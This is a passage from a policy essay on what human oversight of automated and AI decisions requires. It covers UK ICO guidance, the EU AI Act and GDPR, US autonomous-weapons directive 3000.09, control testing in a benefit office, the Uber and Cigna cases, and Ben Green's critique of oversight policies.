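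The ICO planned to issue the final guidance in the summer of 2026. It must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027. In November, Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming and reported that the ICO was collecting evidence about AI agents. The ICO expects organisations to choose an agent's level of autonomy deliberately and to set approval thresholds that match the risk.

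### Appropriate levels of judgment in weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every situation.

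This flexibility is useful because some weapons leave people much less time for judgment than others. A ship that defends itself against incoming missiles may have to fire within seconds, so its crew must exercise their judgment earlier, when they switch on the automatic mode and choose what it may engage. A drone that searches for a vehicle for six hours leaves time for somebody to examine each target. Any fixed rule would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the drone. The directive also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, which makes up for some of its vagueness.

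But this means nobody can show that a weapon fails the requirement. The contractor, the tester and the commander may each have a different level in mind, and the level they accept can fall over the years while the text stays the same. Anna Rosalie Greipl describes another problem in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). She argues that the law of armed conflict assumes an idealised decision maker who is rational and in control of the technology, whereas decision-support systems influence how people see a situation. For example, a system that looks for threats in the way people walk may mistake a disabled civilian for a threat. If its answer fits what an officer already believed, the officer is unlikely to notice the mistake, despite having formally exercised judgment. Greipl thinks that requiring officers to take more time may help but will probably not be enough.

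The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" may soon change or become law. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, which was due by 3 September. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how he would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or curtailed human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee has put the phrase into its draft defence bill, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill does not detail what this judgment would look like. Enacting the bill would therefore make the phrase harder for a defence secretary to remove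 without helping testers check whether a system complies with it.

Other governments use different words. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists "appropriate human oversight" in British policy and "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in NATO's principles. In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement to the UN group of experts on autonomous weapons. Oversight, judgment and control are different requirements, so states could each follow their own wording and still build very different weapons. The UN group has met since 2017 without agreeing on a treaty, and it works by consensus, so a single state can block a result. It was due to report to a conference of its parent convention's members in November 2026.

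The Pentagon could keep the flexible phrase as a parent requirement and have each weapon's specification state what it requires for that weapon. For the ship, a clause might read: "For each activation, the commander shall decide the area, the duration and the types of target that the system may engage." A different clause would suit the drone, and testers could check each system against its own clause.

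The table compares the four legal texts. The GDPR row assumes that no exception applies.

| Text | Presence | Power to intervene | Judgment in the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Somebody must hold the oversight role | Required | Two people must confirm a remote biometric match, with exceptions; otherwise not required |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Required for significant decisions | Required, on the regulators' reading | More than a token review |
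| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Optional, but safeguards apply without it | Part of the test of involvement | The person should consider the relevant factors, in the ICO's draft |
| Directive 3000.09 | Depends on the weapon | The design must allow it | "Appropriate levels" |

### From a sentence in a policy to a working control

Organisations usually turn such laws into their own documents. Many follow the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It recommends that an organisation define, assess and document its processes for human oversight, and distinguish the roles of people who use an AI system from those of people who oversee it. A benefit office that follows it will find out whether anyone has the job of stopping the system. But the framework sets no standard for the quality of oversight, so an office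 may document its process well and still allow only 1.7 minutes for each claim.

An article in Mondaq, a legal news service, examines a sentence that appears in many policies and contracts: "AI generated outputs shall be subject to human review." It distinguishes three things that people call a control. The stated control is the sentence itself. The operating control is whatever makes the review happen, such as a reviewer's training, time and authority. The third is evidence that the operating control worked in a particular case or period. An organisation can have any one of these without the others. For example, its officers may review outputs carefully but keep no record, or there may be flawless records of reviews that nobody carried out.

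The article gives eight elements for testing a control. The table applies them to the benefit office and separates evidence that is easy to produce from evidence that would persuade a sceptical auditor.

| Element | Operating control | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The system holds every proposed penalty | A policy that defines "high-risk outputs" | The number of penalties sent, compared with the number of signed findings |
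| Actor | Only trained fraud assessors can sign | An organisation chart | Login records, matched with the training register |
| Information | The file opens with the claimant's explanation | A picture of the screen | Results on test files where only the explanation reveals an error |
| Authority | Officers cancel penalties without consent | A job description | Later appraisals of the officers who cancelled most |
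| Timing | The notice waits for the finding | A process diagram | Time stamps on findings and notices |
| Evidence | Officers write down their reasons | A ticked box | Reasons that mention facts found only in that file |
| Response | A cancelled penalty stops at once | A complaints address | Bank records for a sample of cancelled penalties |
| Feedback | Officers and supplier learn of tribunal rulings | Minutes of a meeting | Changes to the screen or training after a ruling |

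The sentence in the policy specifies none of these elements, nor when the review happens. According to the article, reviewing an action afterwards is a different control from approving it in advance. A claimant who pays her rent on the first of the month could lose her flat if the review comes only afterwards.

Ordinary documents can supply the missing parts. A job description can state that an officer may cancel a penalty on her own authority and that her manager will not count cancellations in her appraisal. A procurement contract can require the supplier to announce each update in advance, let the office refuse it, and provide a way to plant test files. These terms are easier to get before signing, because a supplier has little reason to add a testing function to a system the office has already paid for. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance* adds that an agency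 should decide before deployment who can suspend the system and who accepts responsibility if it fails.

The impact assessment can then bring together the caseload, the contract's terms and the test results. An auditor who checks only whether the assessment exists has confirmed only that the control is stated. Auditors have long asked whether a control's design is sound, whether the organisation has put it in place, and whether it worked throughout the period. The third question takes longest to answer, because the auditor has to sample penalties and trace each one back to what the officer read.

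### Cases that tested whether review was real

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824.99 million euros over automated decisions about its drivers. According to a notice from the French regulator, *Automated decisions* (CNIL, 2026), the Dutch authority found no human intervention when Uber suspended drivers suspected of fraud or deactivated those with low customer ratings. Uber disputes this and has said it will appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

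The size of the fine gives companies a reason to involve people in such decisions, but the case gives little guidance on what those people have to do, because an authority that finds nobody in the process does not need to assess the quality of human review. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* says that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to be sufficient either.

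In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not satisfied that their involvement had been more than symbolic. Uber had to prove that the review was real, and stating that people had taken part was not enough.

In the United States, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches after an algorithm flagged them, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. In March 2025, a federal judge in California let part of a lawsuit over the practice go ahead but did not decide whether the doctors had reviewed the claims. Still, a simple time record can reveal how little time reviewers spend on each case, as the benefit office's log would if an officer signed 400 findings in an afternoon.

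The ICO talked to more than 30 British employers about automated recruitment and found, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*, that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight. These employers are not a random sample, so the findings don't show how common the problem is. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

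In these inquiries, courts and regulators asked whether a person took part, what power that person had and how long the review took. The answers can show that a review was a sham, but they cannot distinguish a careful reviewer from one who looks at each file for six minutes and then adopts the score. As far as is known, none of the inquiries tested whether reviewers would catch planted errors.

### Green's objection

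Ben Green's article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) goes further and argues that better enforcement would not solve the problem. He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made without any human, some emphasise that officials remain free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and some require the human part to be meaningful. His argument has three steps:

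1. These policies depend on people to recognise when an algorithm is wrong and correct it.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore fail to protect anyone, while making governments and the public more comfortable with algorithms that they ought to reject.

The third step in the argument is that a weak safeguard can itself cause harm. Suppose a ministry hesitates to buy a system that wrongly flags one claimant in six. If the supplier promises that an officer will check every flag, the ministry may buy it. If the officers then catch few of the mistakes, claimants are worse off than they would have been without the promise, because the ministry would have rejected the system. The promise also lets the ministry blame a front-line employee for the system's mistakes.

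Green proposes to reverse the burden of proof. At present, an agency can adopt an algorithm and add a reviewer, and critics then have to show that the reviewer does not help. Under his proposal, the agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that its officials can oversee the system as planned. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Article 27 of the AI Act is much weaker, because it only requires the agency to describe its oversight and notify an authority.

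Experiments show that people often oversee algorithms badly. One reply to the second step is that results vary with workload, training and the order in which people see the evidence, all of which a designer can change. Green can accept this, since he allows human oversight that is supported by evidence. The reply therefore supports his demand for testing more than it refutes his argument.

A more serious reply is that human judgment has purposes besides catching errors. If the office owes the woman individual consideration, that duty holds even if its officers do not reduce mistakes. A reviewer who considers nothing would still fail to meet it. The office would have to prove that officers read and weigh each claimant's account, instead of proving that they improve accuracy.

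Defenders of algorithms can also object that Green's burden of proof applies only to proposed systems. Nobody makes an office prove that its officers decide well without a system, although two of them may reach opposite findings on the same file. If approval takes three years, claimants live with those inconsistencies in the meantime. An agency could meet this objection by measuring its officers' present decisions in the same study, so that the public can compare the proposed system with actual officers instead of ideal ones.

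Public approval is the least developed part of the proposal. Few people will attend a hearing on fraud detection in a benefit office, and those who do may be hostile to claimants. A majority can approve a system that treats a minority badly. Approval would therefore need to supplement legal rights, and elected representatives might reasonably reserve full hearings for systems that can take away someone's income, home or liberty. Requiring evidence before use is easier to defend, and an office could adopt that requirement now, without a new law.

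### Reopening a requirement

Even good evidence goes out of date. The limit of 70 claims a day assumed that a review takes six minutes, and the office's tests were of one version of one system. Article 27 requires a deployer to update its assessment if it considers that something has changed, which leaves the office to decide whether it has noticed. The presidential memorandum on weapons uses the calendar instead. A yearly review is hard to forget, but a supplier may replace the model a week after it. The benefit office could keep a yearly review and also reopen the requirement whenever one of these things happens:

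- **The system changes.** The supplier alters the model, its data, its flagging threshold or its tasks, for example by letting it draft findings.
- **The caseload changes.** The average time per review falls below five minutes over a month, or officers report that the files have become harder.
- **The evidence changes.** Officers no longer meet the 80% standard on planted errors, or a tribunal overturns three findings in a quarter for the same reason.

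The specification should also cover the period before officers pass the test. If the system has changed, the office could keep using the old version until they pass with the new one. If it cannot keep the old version, it should stop issuing fraud penalties until then, since claimants would still repay what they owe.

Reopening a requirement can weaken it as well as strengthen it. A manager who wants officers to review 100 claims a day should have to show that they catch as many planted errors as they do at 70, with no more false alarms. This applies Green's burden of proof within the office. The reasons recorded beside each clause determine which evidence counts.

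If only the official responsible for the scheme could ask for a review, she would have to criticise her own decision. Officers should also have the right to ask because they see the screens and the queue, and their union could ask on behalf of those who fear their manager. So should claimants and their advisers, who see the consequences, and tribunals and auditors, who see patterns in them. The right could entitle them to a written answer with reasons from the responsible official within 30 working days, and to an appeal to an outside body if she refuses, without giving them the power to decide the outcome.

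Organisations need this right too, along with access to overall figures, because one claimant cannot tell whether her case was unusual. The investigation of Uber began with a complaint that the French Ligue des droits de l'Homme brought in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. A Swiss digital-rights group helped drivers obtain data about the decisions. The Dutch authority ruled on the automated decisions six years later. A ruling that took as long would come too late for the woman in the benefit case, who would lose her benefit for six months.
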